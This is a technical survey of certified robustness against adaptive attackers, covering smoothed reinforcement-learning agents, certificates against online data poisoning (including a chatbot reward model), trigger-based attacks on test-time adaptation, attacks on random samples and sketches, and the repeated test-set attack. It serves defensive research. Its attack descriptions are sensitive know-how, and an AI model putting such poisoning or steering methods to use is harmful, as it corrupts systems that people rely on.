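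She gains because neither option at the second step is better in every situation. The switch usually gives stronger evidence of an attack, but only the dial can give conclusive evidence. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that the lack of a consistent ranking is the general obstacle. Except in some degenerate cases, adaptivity leaves the guarantee equally strong for every possible budget only if all combinations of steps can be ranked so that a higher-ranked combination is at least as easy to detect with every test. Most families of noise do not meet this condition, but Gaussian steps do because the single number √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …) describes any combination of them.

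A per-item budget may remove the problem. If, at every step, one permitted change is at least as easy to detect as all the others, the worst attack makes that change every time. An exact calculation for fixed changes therefore also covers an adaptive attacker, for any noise distribution.

For a total budget, an engineer can convert the amount each step reveals into a Gaussian equivalent and add the squares. A switch whose reading is wrong a quarter of the time has a Gaussian equivalent of 1.35. The conversion wastes some of the budget. Regehr and colleagues find that, when each step reveals very little, it counts π/2 times as much as necessary for noise like the switch's. They give a more careful rule that avoids the excess. Uniform noise has no finite Gaussian equivalent, because some values can occur only under attack.

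General results also exist for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the most common measure. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) achieves the rate of a standard bound for privacy losses fixed in advance, provided the analyst sets the target privacy level beforehand. Regehr and colleagues show that if the analyst instead uses exact accounting as though the losses had been fixed, the true privacy loss for symmetric noise exceeds the intended one by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. This bound limits how badly such a certificate can fail, but an engineer would need the constants to use it.

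### From clean episodes to a guaranteed reward

The theorem concerns the probability of one outcome, but an engineer usually wants a bound on the average reward. Kumar and colleagues obtain it from episodes without an attacker:

1. Run the noisy agent for m episodes and record the total reward of each.
2. For every reward level x, find the share of episodes that reached it, and subtract an allowance for sampling error. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives an allowance of √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), which is valid for all levels at once with confidence 1 − α.
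3. Apply Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) to each of the resulting probabilities.
4. Integrate over x. For a reward that is never negative, the average equals the area under the curve of these probabilities.

Suppose an agent plays a game worth up to 3 points and, after the allowance, scores at least 1 point with probability 0.98, at least 2 with probability 0.90, and all 3 with probability 0.60. Its average score is then at least 0.98 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 2.48. For B = 0.5σ, the three probabilities fall at worst to 0.94, 0.78 and 0.40, so the average score under attack is at least 2.12.

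The procedure needs a known minimum reward. Even if no sampled episode scored below 0, the allowance leaves a small probability that other episodes would, and without a known minimum those episodes could lower the average without limit.

Since the procedure bounds the probability of every reward level, the same episodes can also be used to bound the chance of a very low reward, or the average of any increasing function of the reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* certifies a bound for one such function, the exponential utility.

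### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two simple control problems and two Atari games. They also added noise during training, and computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole, in Freeway it crosses a busy road, and in Mountain Car it drives a weak car up a hill. The table's fifth column follows from the formula, and the last is based on their running times on one graphics processor.

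| Task | New observation | Reward | Steps | Change per step at which a 90% chance falls to 50% | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 numbers | 1 per step while the pole is up | up to 200 | 0.09σ | about half an hour |
| Pong, one point | 84 × 84 image | 1 for winning the point | about 100 | 0.13σ | over an hour |
| Freeway | 84 × 84 image | 1 per crossing | 250 | 0.08σ | almost 4 hours |
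| Mountain Car | 2 numbers | 1 for reaching the top | up to 999 | 0.04σ | about 2 hours |

For Cartpole and one-point Pong, the reward guaranteed against every attacker was higher than the reward undefended agents obtained under a single practical attack. Kumar and colleagues do not make this claim for Freeway or Mountain Car. Certificates guaranteeing that an action stays the same would not have worked in Mountain Car, because the agent sets its acceleration on a continuous scale.

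Another experiment compared two Cartpole agents, one that used only the latest observation and one that used the last five. The latest observation contains everything needed to balance the pole. Without smoothing, the five-observation agent was much easier to attack, probably because its network had 20 inputs instead of 4. Smoothing gave useful certificates for both agents.

Even an agent that wins all 10,000 sampled episodes has a limited certificate. The lower limit on its chance of winning is 99.97% at 95% confidence, so the guaranteed chance falls to one half when B reaches 3.43σ.

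The total budget also makes the method unsuitable for an attacker who can change every pixel a little. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one brightness level out of 255 has a Euclidean norm of 0.33, or 3.3 over 100 images. To guarantee that a 90% chance of winning stays above one half, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.6 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would obscure the image. Zhang and colleagues certified every action of a Pong agent against this attacker by bounding the network's output. Policy smoothing is better suited to an attacker who has a limited total budget but can spend it on a few critical frames.

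Atari games are deterministic by default, so an agent could be perfectly robust by memorising a winning sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. To rule this out, Kumar and colleagues used versions of the games that sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random.

### Why a full game of Pong is harder

Kumar and colleagues show that their bound is tight by constructing a one-step game in which an attacker reaches it. The game works like the worst-case classifier for a single input. The agent gets the full reward if the first number in its noisy observation is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above its true value, and nothing otherwise. An attacker who raises that number by B lowers the agent's probability of success exactly to the bound.

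Therefore, no better formula that uses only p, σ and B can hold for every game. But a long game may be far more robust than this one, because each change may affect only a small part of the reward.

In a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 points, the guaranteed reward was no longer higher than what an undefended agent obtained under attack. Kumar and colleagues explain that their worst case lets one change affect all future rewards, whereas in Pong little carries over from one point to the next. To lower the average result per point, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of points, but the agent does not tolerate more noise in a longer game.

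An idealised match suggests that sampling error may also matter. In this match, the agent plays 20 independent points and wins each with probability 0.9, so it scores 18 on average. Every point is as sensitive to attack as the one-step game. The most damaging attack then divides the budget equally among the points. The table compares the resulting score with the guarantee, assuming the sampled matches reflect the true probabilities.

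| Average score | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Under the most damaging attack | 17.1 | 16.0 |
| Guaranteed, if the score distribution is known exactly | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Guaranteed from 10,000 matches, with a separate limit for each score | 16.3 | 13.5 |
| Guaranteed from 10,000 matches, with the DKW allowance | 14.9 | 9.2 |

If the score distribution is known exactly, the guarantee is close to what the attacker can achieve. Most of the loss in the last row comes from the DKW allowance, which is 1.36 percentage points at every score. The formula magnifies this allowance, so at B = 2σ even a score that every sampled match reached has a guaranteed probability of only 58%. Setting a separate limit for each score recovers most of the loss, because those limits are much closer to the sampled share when that share is near 0 or 1.

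Kumar and colleagues used the DKW allowance for full Pong and separate limits for Cartpole, where they gave slightly better certificates. Real points are not independent, and the noisy agent may win fewer of them, so the idealised match does not prove that sampling error caused the failure. Recomputing the certificate with separate limits would be an easy way to test this, since it can use the same episodes.

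### CROP's bounds on actions and rewards

*CROP* appeared in the same year as policy smoothing and offers several certificates for agents that use Q-learning. It limits how much an attacker can change the input at each step. A limit of ε per step gives the attacker a total budget of ε√H over H steps.

Two of the certificates add noise to the observations once per step, as policy smoothing does. One of them bounds the average reward using only the clean average and the range between the lowest and highest possible rewards. Under this bound, the average falls by at most √(2/π) × ε√H/σ times the range. On the idealised match with a total budget of σ, this guarantees only 2 of the 18 points. The constant could be halved, because the steepest slope of Φ is 1/√(2π), but the bound would still guarantee only 10 points.

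The other bound is on a percentile of the reward. The median reward under attack is at least as high as the clean reward at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ). When the total budget ε√H equals σ, this is the 16th percentile, which is 17 points in the idealised match. In *CROP*'s experiments, the percentile bound was much tighter than the bound on the average.

The proofs of both bounds treat the attacker's changes over the episode as one fixed list, so they do not by themselves cover an attacker who reacts to earlier noise. The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma extends the bounds to such attackers, because it gives the same formula for them.

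The third reward certificate uses noise differently. At each step, the agent evaluates every action on many noisy copies of its observation, averages the values, and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose possible values range from 0 to 1 and the three best actions average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The agent keeps its choice for any change up to

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)] = 0.29σ.

The same calculation with 0.3 in place of 0.6 shows that the system will not choose the third action for changes up to 0.68σ. An attacker with a limit of 0.5σ can therefore make it take the second-best action but not the third. *CROP* follows both the best and second-best actions, repeats the calculation in each new state, and builds a tree of every course the episode could take. The lowest reward in the tree is a lower bound on the reward for the whole episode.

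The tree search solves the problem of a single uncertified action, but only when the tree stays small. It reuses results for repeated states and drops branches that cannot affect the outcome, but the number of branches can still grow exponentially. The environment must also be deterministic, because otherwise one action could lead to many different states.

*CROP* compares nine training methods and obtains much stronger certificates on Freeway than on Pong. On Freeway, the most robust agents improved as the noise increased to σ = 1, while on Pong nearly all agents did best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The tree search gave useful bounds on Pong only for very small changes. On Freeway, the best agents' guaranteed rewards often equalled their rewards under an actual attack, so neither the bound nor the attack could be improved in those cases. Some agents that did equally well under attack had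 very different certificates. On Pong, the certified radius rose and fell in a regular pattern, so training could concentrate on the moments when it is small.

### Training agents for a better certificate

Policy smoothing can be applied to any agent, but some agents get much better certificates than others. Training with noise helps an agent play well on noisy observations, but it doesn't directly reward a large certified radius. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) report that the guaranteed reward of noise-trained agents is well below what the same agents earn without noise, and that it falls quickly to zero as the budget grows.

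Wang and colleagues' method, CAMP, penalises the agent during training when its best action is worth only slightly more than its second-best on a noisy observation. A wide gap makes it harder for an attacker to change the action. Adding this penalty directly to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its values, because raising the top value is an easy way to widen the gap. They therefore train a second network without the penalty. The main network is trained to match the second network's choices, and the penalty applies only where the second network also gives the chosen action the higher value.

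The argument linking the gap to the certified radius relies on approximations, including the assumption that the network's values are close to optimal. These approximations affect how well the training works but not whether the certificate is valid, because Wang and colleagues compute the final certificate by policy smoothing. They report up to twice the guaranteed reward of earlier training methods at the same budget. CAMP works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, so it does not apply to the continuous controls of Mountain Car.

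## Certifying a system that learns from the stream or summarises it

An altered item stops affecting a model with a window of 50 items after 50 steps. A spam filter that keeps training on the messages its users report has no such limit, because each message changes the weights used in every later decision. Systems that act on a random sample or a running count of their inputs have the same problem. For all of them, a certificate has to bound an attacker's effect on the stored state.

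### Poisoning a model while it learns

Poisoning is an attack on a model's training data. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first general certificate against an attacker who watches the model being updated and adapts the poisoned data. The model receives one data point z at a time, which changes its parameters from θ to θ′ = F(θ, z). With a fixed probability, say 5%, the point comes from the attacker, who knows the whole history of the parameters and may send any point in an allowed set. Otherwise, it is drawn independently from the ordinary data. The certificate bounds the long-run average of a loss, which measures how badly the current parameters perform.

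The next parameters depend only on the current ones, the attacker's choice and chance. Training is therefore a dynamical system of the same kind as an agent's environment, except that here the attacker is the one choosing actions. To bound her total reward, take any function h(θ) that is never negative, and let C be the largest value of

loss(θ) + average of h(θ′) − h(θ)

over all parameters θ and all points the attacker may send. One can think of h(θ) as damage already stored in the parameters, which later steps will pay out. At every step, the loss is at most C + h(θ) − average of h(θ′). When these limits are summed over T steps, each h cancels against the next, apart from the first and the last. The average loss is therefore at most C + h(θ₁)/T, where θ₁ is the starting point, and the second term vanishes in the long run. The attacker's knowledge makes no difference, because C already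 covers every θ she could see and every reply she could make.

Bose and colleagues prove the long-run bound using linear programming duality, which also shows that, under suitable conditions, the best choice of h makes the bound equal the worst possible loss. In practice, they restrict h to quadratic functions so that a standard convex solver can find the best one.

### A worked example: estimating a mean

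Suppose a system estimates the mean of a stream of numbers by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new number. The ordinary numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the attacker supplies 5% of the stream, and her numbers must lie between −5 and 5. The loss is θ², the squared error. With h(θ) = 7θ², the expression above becomes

−0.33θ² + 0.063θz + 0.0035z² + 0.0665,

where z is the attacker's number. It is largest at z = 5 and θ ≈ 0.48, where it equals 0.229. No attacker can push the average squared error above that in the long run. If the estimate starts at 1, the average over the first 1,000 steps is at most 0.236.

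An attacker who has to plan ahead does best by always sending 5, which gives an average squared error of 0.175. An attacker who watches the estimate can do more damage by sending 5 when it is positive and −5 when it is negative, which always pushes it further from the truth. The table shows how the step size affects the result, using the best multiple of θ² for h in each row.

| Step towards each new number | Squared error without attack | Under the best fixed plan | Certified limit for any attacker |
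|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.175 | 0.229 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.083 |

Small steps give strong certificates, but the system then takes longer to notice when the true mean changes.

Bose and colleagues propose a different defence for this task, adding Gaussian noise to every update. They chose the shape of the noise using ten example distributions in 20 dimensions and tested it on 50 new ones, reporting much lower errors than without noise. This result is hard to reconcile with their own formula, where noise only adds a positive term to the certificate, so the optimisation should choose no noise. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the certified limit from 0.229 to 0.298. Noise also cannot reduce the loss that the best attacker achieves, because the update is linear and the loss is convex. The reported errors may be lower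 because the simulated attacker was weaker than the best one.

### Why a certificate for a fixed training set is not enough

Earlier certificates against poisoning assume that the attacker alters a data set once, before training begins. Even the closest earlier work, which considers poisoning spread over time, assumes that the attacker makes all changes to a stored data set at once.

Some of these certificates also hold against an attacker who adapts. If training is deterministic, a proof that covers every data set with up to 100 altered points applies to her too, like the worst-case bounds for a window. But an attacker who supplies 5% of a stream reaches that limit after about 2,000 items, and the proof does not cover what she alters after that. Other certificates average over random noise in training, or over the clean data. An attacker who sees the parameters after each update learns about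 both before she chooses her next point, so the average in the proof no longer applies.

The new framework assumes that chance decides which points the attacker controls, so she cannot save her 5% for a critical moment. This assumption fits a service where a small share of the users are hostile and each arrives at random, but not one where a single attacker can send a burst of messages.

### Linear classifiers and reward models

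Bose and colleagues certify a linear model that learns to separate two classes. It uses the hinge loss, which is zero for a correct prediction with a sufficient margin and at least 1 for a wrong one, so an upper bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the error rate.

The calculation is harder than for the mean because a data point changes the model only if its margin is too small, which depends on θ. The method solves one problem in which the attacker's point triggers an update and another in which it does not, and takes the larger bound. For each ordinary point, a variable equals 1 if the point triggers an update and 0 if it does not, and the method lets this variable take any value in between. This makes the problem convex but loosens the bound.

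The experiments used pairs of classes from three image collections. A fixed, pretrained network turned each image into features, which the researchers reduced to 30 dimensions, and only the linear model on top learned from the stream. The attacker supplied 1% to 5% of the points. For handwritten digits, the researchers chose the learning rate and the regularisation (a pull that shrinks the parameters towards zero) on pairs such as 4 and 9, then tested the result on 1 and 7. In all the image experiments, the loss under the strongest of three attacks stayed below the certificate. The researchers also certified a linear reward model, which predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answer. Developers use such models to train language models, and the ratings the reward models learn from may come from unknown users.

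The long-run bound can take a very large number of steps to apply. Regularisation alone halves an old contribution to the parameters in about 2,300 steps at the largest settings the researchers tried, and in about 4.6 million at the smallest. Until the bound applies, the starting parameters can still matter, and the bound alone does not limit the loss.

### Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

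Some deployed models keep adjusting to their inputs without being given the right answers. This is called test-time adaptation, and it helps when, for example, a camera's images become darker than those in the training data. Many methods adjust the weights to make the model more confident in its predictions. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarises earlier attacks on such models, in which a few malicious inputs in a test batch substantially reduced accuracy. One of these attacks used inputs prepared on a substitute model and worked against several adaptation methods.

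An operator could notice a drop in accuracy, but *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that is harder to spot. The model learns to misclassify only inputs that carry the attacker's trigger and behaves almost normally on all others. The attacker needs no access to the original training.

A low certified loss on ordinary inputs would not rule out this attack. The framework of Bose and colleagues lets the defender choose which inputs the loss refers to, so it could in principle measure errors on inputs with a trigger, but only if the defender knew the trigger. The published calculations also cover only linear models with labelled data, not deep networks that learn from their own predictions.

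### Steering a random sample

A system that cannot store its whole stream may keep a random sample and use it to estimate quantities such as the median. Bernoulli sampling keeps each item with a fixed probability p. Reservoir sampling keeps exactly k items, and each new item may replace a random item in the sample. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study an attacker who sees the current sample before sending each item.

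To attack Bernoulli sampling, she sends the number in the middle of a range. If the system keeps it, she continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. The table shows six steps with whole numbers between 0 and 64.

| Step | Current range | Number sent | Kept in the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 64 | 32 | No |
| 2 | 0 to 32 | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 16 to 32 | 24 | No |
| 4 | 16 to 24 | 20 | No |
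| 5 | 16 to 20 | 18 | Yes |
| 6 | 18 to 20 | 19 | No |

The sample contains 16 and 18, the two smallest numbers in the stream. Every sampled number is therefore at most 18, compared with only a third of the numbers in the stream. The attack works whatever the results of the coin tosses, because each new number is larger than everything the system has kept and smaller than everything it has rejected. It is almost as effective against reservoir sampling.

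After six steps, the attacker has run out of whole numbers. When the system keeps few items, she can make the range last longer by sending numbers near the top of it, because a rejection, the usual outcome, then removes only a small part of the range. Even so, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's proof that this attack succeeds on a stream of 1,000 items requires more than 10¹²⁴ possible values.

### How large the sample has to be

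With fewer possible values, a larger sample restores the guarantee. Suppose the sample has to answer N questions of the form "what share of the stream lies in this set?", each to within ε. A reservoir sample does so with probability at least 1 − δ, even against this attacker, if

k ≥ 2 × [ln N + ln(2/δ)] / ε².

The required sample size does not depend on the length of the stream. Estimating the median and all other percentiles means estimating, for each possible value b, the share of items that are at most b. The table gives the sample sizes for an error of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence. The middle column, for a stream fixed in advance, uses the DKW inequality for independent draws.

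| What the sample must estimate | Fixed stream | Attacker who sees the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The share of items in one given set | 1,060 | 4,239 |
| All percentiles of 32-bit numbers | 1,060 | 21,984 |
| All percentiles of 64-bit numbers | 1,060 | 39,728 |

The usual proof for a single set assumes that the number of stream items in the set is fixed before sampling begins, but here the attacker decides that number as she goes. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev instead track the difference between the set's share estimated from the sample and its true share, both scaled by the final stream length n. Under Bernoulli sampling, an item in the set raises this difference by 1/(np) − 1/n if it is sampled, which happens with probability p, and lowers it by 1/n otherwise. The average change is zero whatever the attacker has seen, because the system tosses a new coin after she has chosen the item. A sequence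 with this property is called a martingale, and it rarely moves far from its starting value if its steps are small.

So for one set chosen in advance, adaptivity increases the required sample size by at most a constant factor. The increase is larger when the sample must be accurate for many sets, because the attacker can see which items were sampled and then make the sample inaccurate for whichever set is easiest. An engineer who estimates a fixed model's certified accuracy on a stream needs only one set, the items that are both correctly classified and certified. About 4,200 sampled items are then enough, even if the attacker knows which ones they are.

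The formula applies to the sample at the end of the stream. A reservoir sample needs to be only slightly larger to be representative at every moment.

### Summaries that reveal their randomness

A sketch is a small random summary from which a system can estimate a property of a stream. One sketch, due to Alon, Matias and Szegedy, estimates the sum of the squared counts of all items. It gives each possible item a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds that sign to a single counter each time the item arrives. If one item has arrived three times and another four times, the counter is ±7 when their signs agree and ±1 when they differ. Its square is 49 or 1, which averages to the correct sum, 3² + 4² = 25.

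This average is correct only if the stream does not depend on the signs. An attacker who has worked out that two items have opposite signs can send each of them five times, making the estimate 0 instead of 50. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, stress that the stream can depend on the signs even without an attacker. A network monitor that reroutes traffic when its sketch reports a spike changes the traffic it measures next, so the sketch's later inputs depend on its own random choices.

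*Adaptively Robust Resettable Streaming* (Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack on a system that counts active accounts. The system keeps each new account in a sample with probability 1%, removes it from the sample if it is deleted, and estimates the total as 100 times the sample size. The attacker sees only the published estimate and opens accounts one at a time. Whenever the estimate rises, she knows that the newest account is in the sample and deletes it. After she has opened 1,000 accounts, about 990 are still active, but the estimate is 0.

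### Refreshing or hiding the randomness

One general repair is to keep several sketches with separate random choices and switch to a new one whenever an attacker may have learned too much about the current one. The system publishes a rounded estimate and leaves it unchanged until the true value has moved substantially. While the estimate stays the same, the attacker learns almost nothing. When it changes, the system discards the current sketch and switches to one that has been processing the stream all along but has not influenced any output.

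The system must store one sketch for each change in the published value. If a count can only grow, from one to a billion, about 30 sketches are enough to publish it to within a factor of two, and about 218 to publish it to within 10%. If items can also disappear, the count may rise and fall as often as the attacker likes, and the number of sketches can grow in proportion to the length of the stream.

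Hiding the randomness takes fewer copies of the sketch. The system combines the estimates from k copies and adds noise, using methods from differential privacy, so that the output reveals little about any one copy. This protects the copies for a number of interactions proportional to k². Ignoring constants, a thousand copies last for a million interactions, so a long stream still needs a lot of memory.

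For the account counter, Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues do much better with a system that groups the changes in sample size into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and adds noise once to each block's total. The sample size after seven steps is the sum of the noisy totals for steps 1 to 4, steps 5 and 6, and step 7. Even after a million steps, the sum has at most 20 noisy totals, so the error stays small. The attacker still cannot tell whether a particular account is in the sample. For a stream of T steps, the system needs only about log^{3/2} T times as much memory as the unprotected sample.

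The error limit is a share of the highest count so far, not of the current count. If a million accounts were once active and a thousand are now, a 1% limit allows an error of 10,000. No method that uses little memory can avoid this, even without an attacker. The same paper gives similar algorithms for sums and for several other statistics that grow no faster than the sum. It leaves open the problem of estimating the sum of squares in streams where items can be reset to zero.

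*Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that robustly estimates the sum of squares even when counts can go down as well as up by any amount. Its memory grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of possible items. Many researchers had believed that any such algorithm would need memory proportional to n. That is true for linear sketches, including the one with random signs, because they make all their random choices at the start and an attacker can gradually work those choices out.

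The new algorithm starts fresh sketches in the middle of the stream, so that an old sketch summarises the earlier part and a new one summarises the later part. If the two parts are unrelated, the sum of squares for the whole stream is close to the total of the sums for each part. The algorithm publishes an estimate based on this total and uses the old sketch mainly to check it. If the check fails, the two parts must overlap, so the later part contains information about the earlier one, which the algorithm uses to correct its next estimates. Each sketch therefore has to withstand only a few revealing queries.

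### Attackers with little memory

In these results, the attacker can remember everything, although the system she attacks can remember very little. *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal, ITCS 2026) limits her to k bits of memory that persist between steps. At each step she sees the system's latest output and can draw new random bits, but she does not know how many steps have passed.

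If an adversary has no memory and uses no randomness, her next item depends only on the system's latest output. A system that rounds its outputs to 218 possible values will therefore see at most 218 different items, so it can store an exact count of each. If the adversary has k bits of memory, the number of different items can be up to 2ᵏ times as large.

If she does toss coins, we can imagine that she prepares a separate list of items in advance for each combination of output and memory state, and during the attack only chooses which list to take the next item from. A statistic that ignores the order of the items then depends only on how many she has taken from each list. This leaves few enough possibilities for a standard sketch to handle them all, if the system runs enough copies and takes the median. The memory again grows in proportion to 2ᵏ.

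That growth limits the result to very weak attackers. Counting the steps of a million-item stream takes 20 bits, and at 20 bits the factor is about a million. But even an attacker with no memory can produce streams that defeat most earlier repairs, because she can make the statistic rise and fall often while many different items are present. The paper describes the sum of squares as a case where robust algorithms need exponentially more memory than ordinary ones. The algorithm by Gribelyuk and colleagues has since closed that gap without limiting the attacker's memory.

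### When a random subsample is enough

In some settings, an attacker who sees the data gains much less. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2025) compares two attackers on a statistical task, such as estimating a mean or learning a classifier from a batch of data. The oblivious attacker alters the data distribution within a budget, and the algorithm receives n independent draws from the altered version. The adaptive attacker sees a complete batch of independent draws, then alters it within the same budget per data point. The budget can describe many kinds of attack, such as replacing or deleting 5% of the points, or changing only their labels.

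To protect any algorithm that works on n points from the adaptive attacker, one can collect a larger batch of m points, let her alter it, and then run the algorithm on n points drawn at random from the batch. Blanc and Valiant prove that her chance of causing any given kind of result then differs by at most ε from the oblivious attacker's chance against the original algorithm. A batch size m of order n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴ is enough, where d ≥ 2 is the largest number of values any one point could have after the attack, including its original value.

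An example shows why the subsample helps. Suppose records take 10,000 values with equal probability, and a program estimates the number of values from how often two records match. Among 200 records, about two pairs match on average. An attacker who sees these records can usually remove all the matches by deleting one or two records, which makes the estimate far too high. If she must instead act on a batch of 20,000 records, she faces about 20,000 matching pairs. Deleting 1% of the batch typically removes less than a tenth of them, and a random 200 of the remaining records still contain nearly two matching pairs on average.

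The general bound requires much more data than this. With n = 100, ε = 0.1 and an attacker who can only delete points, n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴ is about 5 × 10¹¹, ignoring constant factors. Some increase is unavoidable, because Blanc and Valiant give a task that requires about √M points when an oblivious attacker deletes data and about M when an adaptive attacker does, where M is the number of possible values.

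The theorem is consistent with the attack on random samples because the two results assume different attackers. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's attacker chooses every item and sees which ones the system has kept before she sends the next. Blanc and Valiant's attacker starts from independent data, can alter only what her budget allows, and has to finish before the system draws its subsample. A spam filter that retrains each night on a random part of the day's messages could meet these conditions for a single night if the clean messages were independent draws. The next day, senders can react to the new filter, and the theorem does not cover that adaptation.

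## Bounding errors when the attacker chooses and repeats inputs

An attacker can't poison a spam filter that never retrains, but can still find out which messages it lets through and then send one of them to everyone. This works even if the filter has no memory, and the attacker doesn't need to perturb the message.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, traces the weakness to the assumption, common to most machine learning, that inputs are independent draws from a single distribution. Robustness research lets the attacker shift the distribution by perturbing inputs, but still assumes that each perturbed input starts from an independent natural draw. Error rates under attack and certified accuracy therefore take the worst case over perturbations but average over starting points. Goodfellow argues that a realistic attacker can often choose the starting points too, and can make each one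 depend on what happened before.

### Finding one mistake and repeating it

His example is the test-set attack, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) had used as a simple check on published defences. The attacker sends ordinary inputs, such as images from a public test set, until the model gets one wrong, then resends that input for as long as she has access. The attack works only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the attacker can tell when an answer is wrong.

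If the model errs on a share r of natural inputs, she needs 1/r queries on average to find a mistake. Out of m queries, about m − 1/r remain, and the model gets all of them wrong. The error rate under attack is therefore roughly

(m − 1/r)/m.

With r = 2% and m = 10,000, the search takes about 50 queries and the error rate reaches 99.5%. For any r above zero, the error rate approaches 100% as m grows.

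To keep the attacked error rate at 5%, the search would have to last 9,500 queries, which requires r to be about 0.0001. Even an r this small is not enough, because the formula assumes every search takes the average time. At r = 0.0001, the attacker finds a mistake within 10,000 queries 63% of the time, and often early enough to repeat it thousands of times. The model's answer to query t is wrong if she has found a mistake by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. Averaging this over all m queries gives the last column of the table.

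| Natural error rate r | Average search | (m − 1/r)/m for m = 10,000 | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 queries | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 queries | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 queries | 0% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 queries | below zero | 4.8% |

A 5% limit therefore requires r to be about 0.00001, or one mistake in 100,000 natural inputs. Goodfellow doubts that even the less demanding 0.0001 is possible for many tasks, because the best possible classifier would still make mistakes more often.

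An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has to search longer. As a rough guide, Goodfellow divides r by the number of classes. With ten classes, the attack in his example needs 500 queries to succeed 95% of the time. A speech recogniser can output so many different sentences that the attack hardly works.

The attacker also needs a safe way to search. In one of Goodfellow's examples, a guard photographs everyone who approaches a building, and a face recognition system checks the photos against a list. Someone who keeps coming back in different patterned glasses risks arrest. In another, a website screens uploads for fake images. An attacker can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, see which one passes, and spread that one widely. A detector that is right 99% of the time offers little protection against this, and passing the detector may make the fake more believable.

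### Why high certified accuracy does not help

Suppose a model has 98% certified accuracy and misclassifies the other 2% of natural inputs. During the test-set attack, every certificate it issues stays true, but nearly all the inputs are copies of a single misclassified one, so the 98% figure no longer applies. Real certified models are easier to attack than this one. The smoothed ImageNet model that Cohen and colleagues certified at radius 0.5 misclassifies a third of unaltered photographs, so an attacker needs about three attempts to find an error.

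A certificate can help the attacker. If the misclassified input she found has a certified radius of 0.5, every version of that input within 0.5 gets the same wrong answer. She can send a slightly different version each time, and a system that checks only for exact duplicates won't detect the repetition.

The sliding-window bound has the same limitation. It caps how far the score can fall below its value on the unattacked stream, but that value may already be zero if the attacker supplies the stream.

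Defences against perturbations can shorten the attacker's search for an error. Gilmer and colleagues found that many of the defences they reviewed increase the error rate on natural inputs. If a defence raises this rate, r, from 2% to 10%, the attacker needs 10 queries instead of 50.

### Randomness, abstention and rate limits

A model that answers at random, with fixed probabilities for each input, makes the attack more complicated but doesn't stop it. The attacker has to estimate how often the model gets each input wrong, then decide whether to repeat the worst one so far or keep looking. If the model's most likely answer to even one input is wrong, the model gets that input wrong more than half the time. Goodfellow concludes that fixed randomness can reduce the long-run error rate to 50% at best, unless the model's most likely answer is right for every input.

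Randomized smoothing usually loses even this benefit. If the network assigns the same wrong class to 60% of noisy copies, a system that runs it once per query is wrong 60% of the time, while one that takes a vote over 1,000 copies is wrong almost every time.

Letting the model abstain lowers r, because it declines some inputs it would have got wrong. If r falls from 2% to 0.2%, the search takes 500 queries and the attack still reaches a 95% error rate over 10,000 queries. A model that abstained whenever a prediction had no certificate would still give wrong answers that have certificates.

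A rate limit mainly delays the attacker. With ten queries per account per day, a 50-query search takes one account five days, or five accounts one day. Once the search is finished, the model can be wrong on every query the attacker is allowed. Goodfellow therefore recommends adding rate limits to a model that changes, so that the model can change before the attacker finishes her search.

### Remembering earlier queries

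The simplest changing model stores every input and abstains on repeats. The attacker gains nothing from repetition, and the error rate she can cause is at most r. No fixed model with any errors can guarantee this against an attacker with unlimited queries. If the application doesn't allow abstention, the model can answer repeated inputs with a random class, so an attacker who wants a particular one of k classes gets it on average once in k attempts.

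Goodfellow presents this as a toy example and points out its weaknesses. Two people who receive the same legitimate email may both submit it to the filter, and the second gets no answer. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy, which forces the defender to reject near-duplicates as well. An attacker who has the model can also search offline. With r = 2%, she must try about 500,000 natural inputs on her own copy to collect 10,000 different mistakes. She then sends each one once and gets an error rate of 100%.

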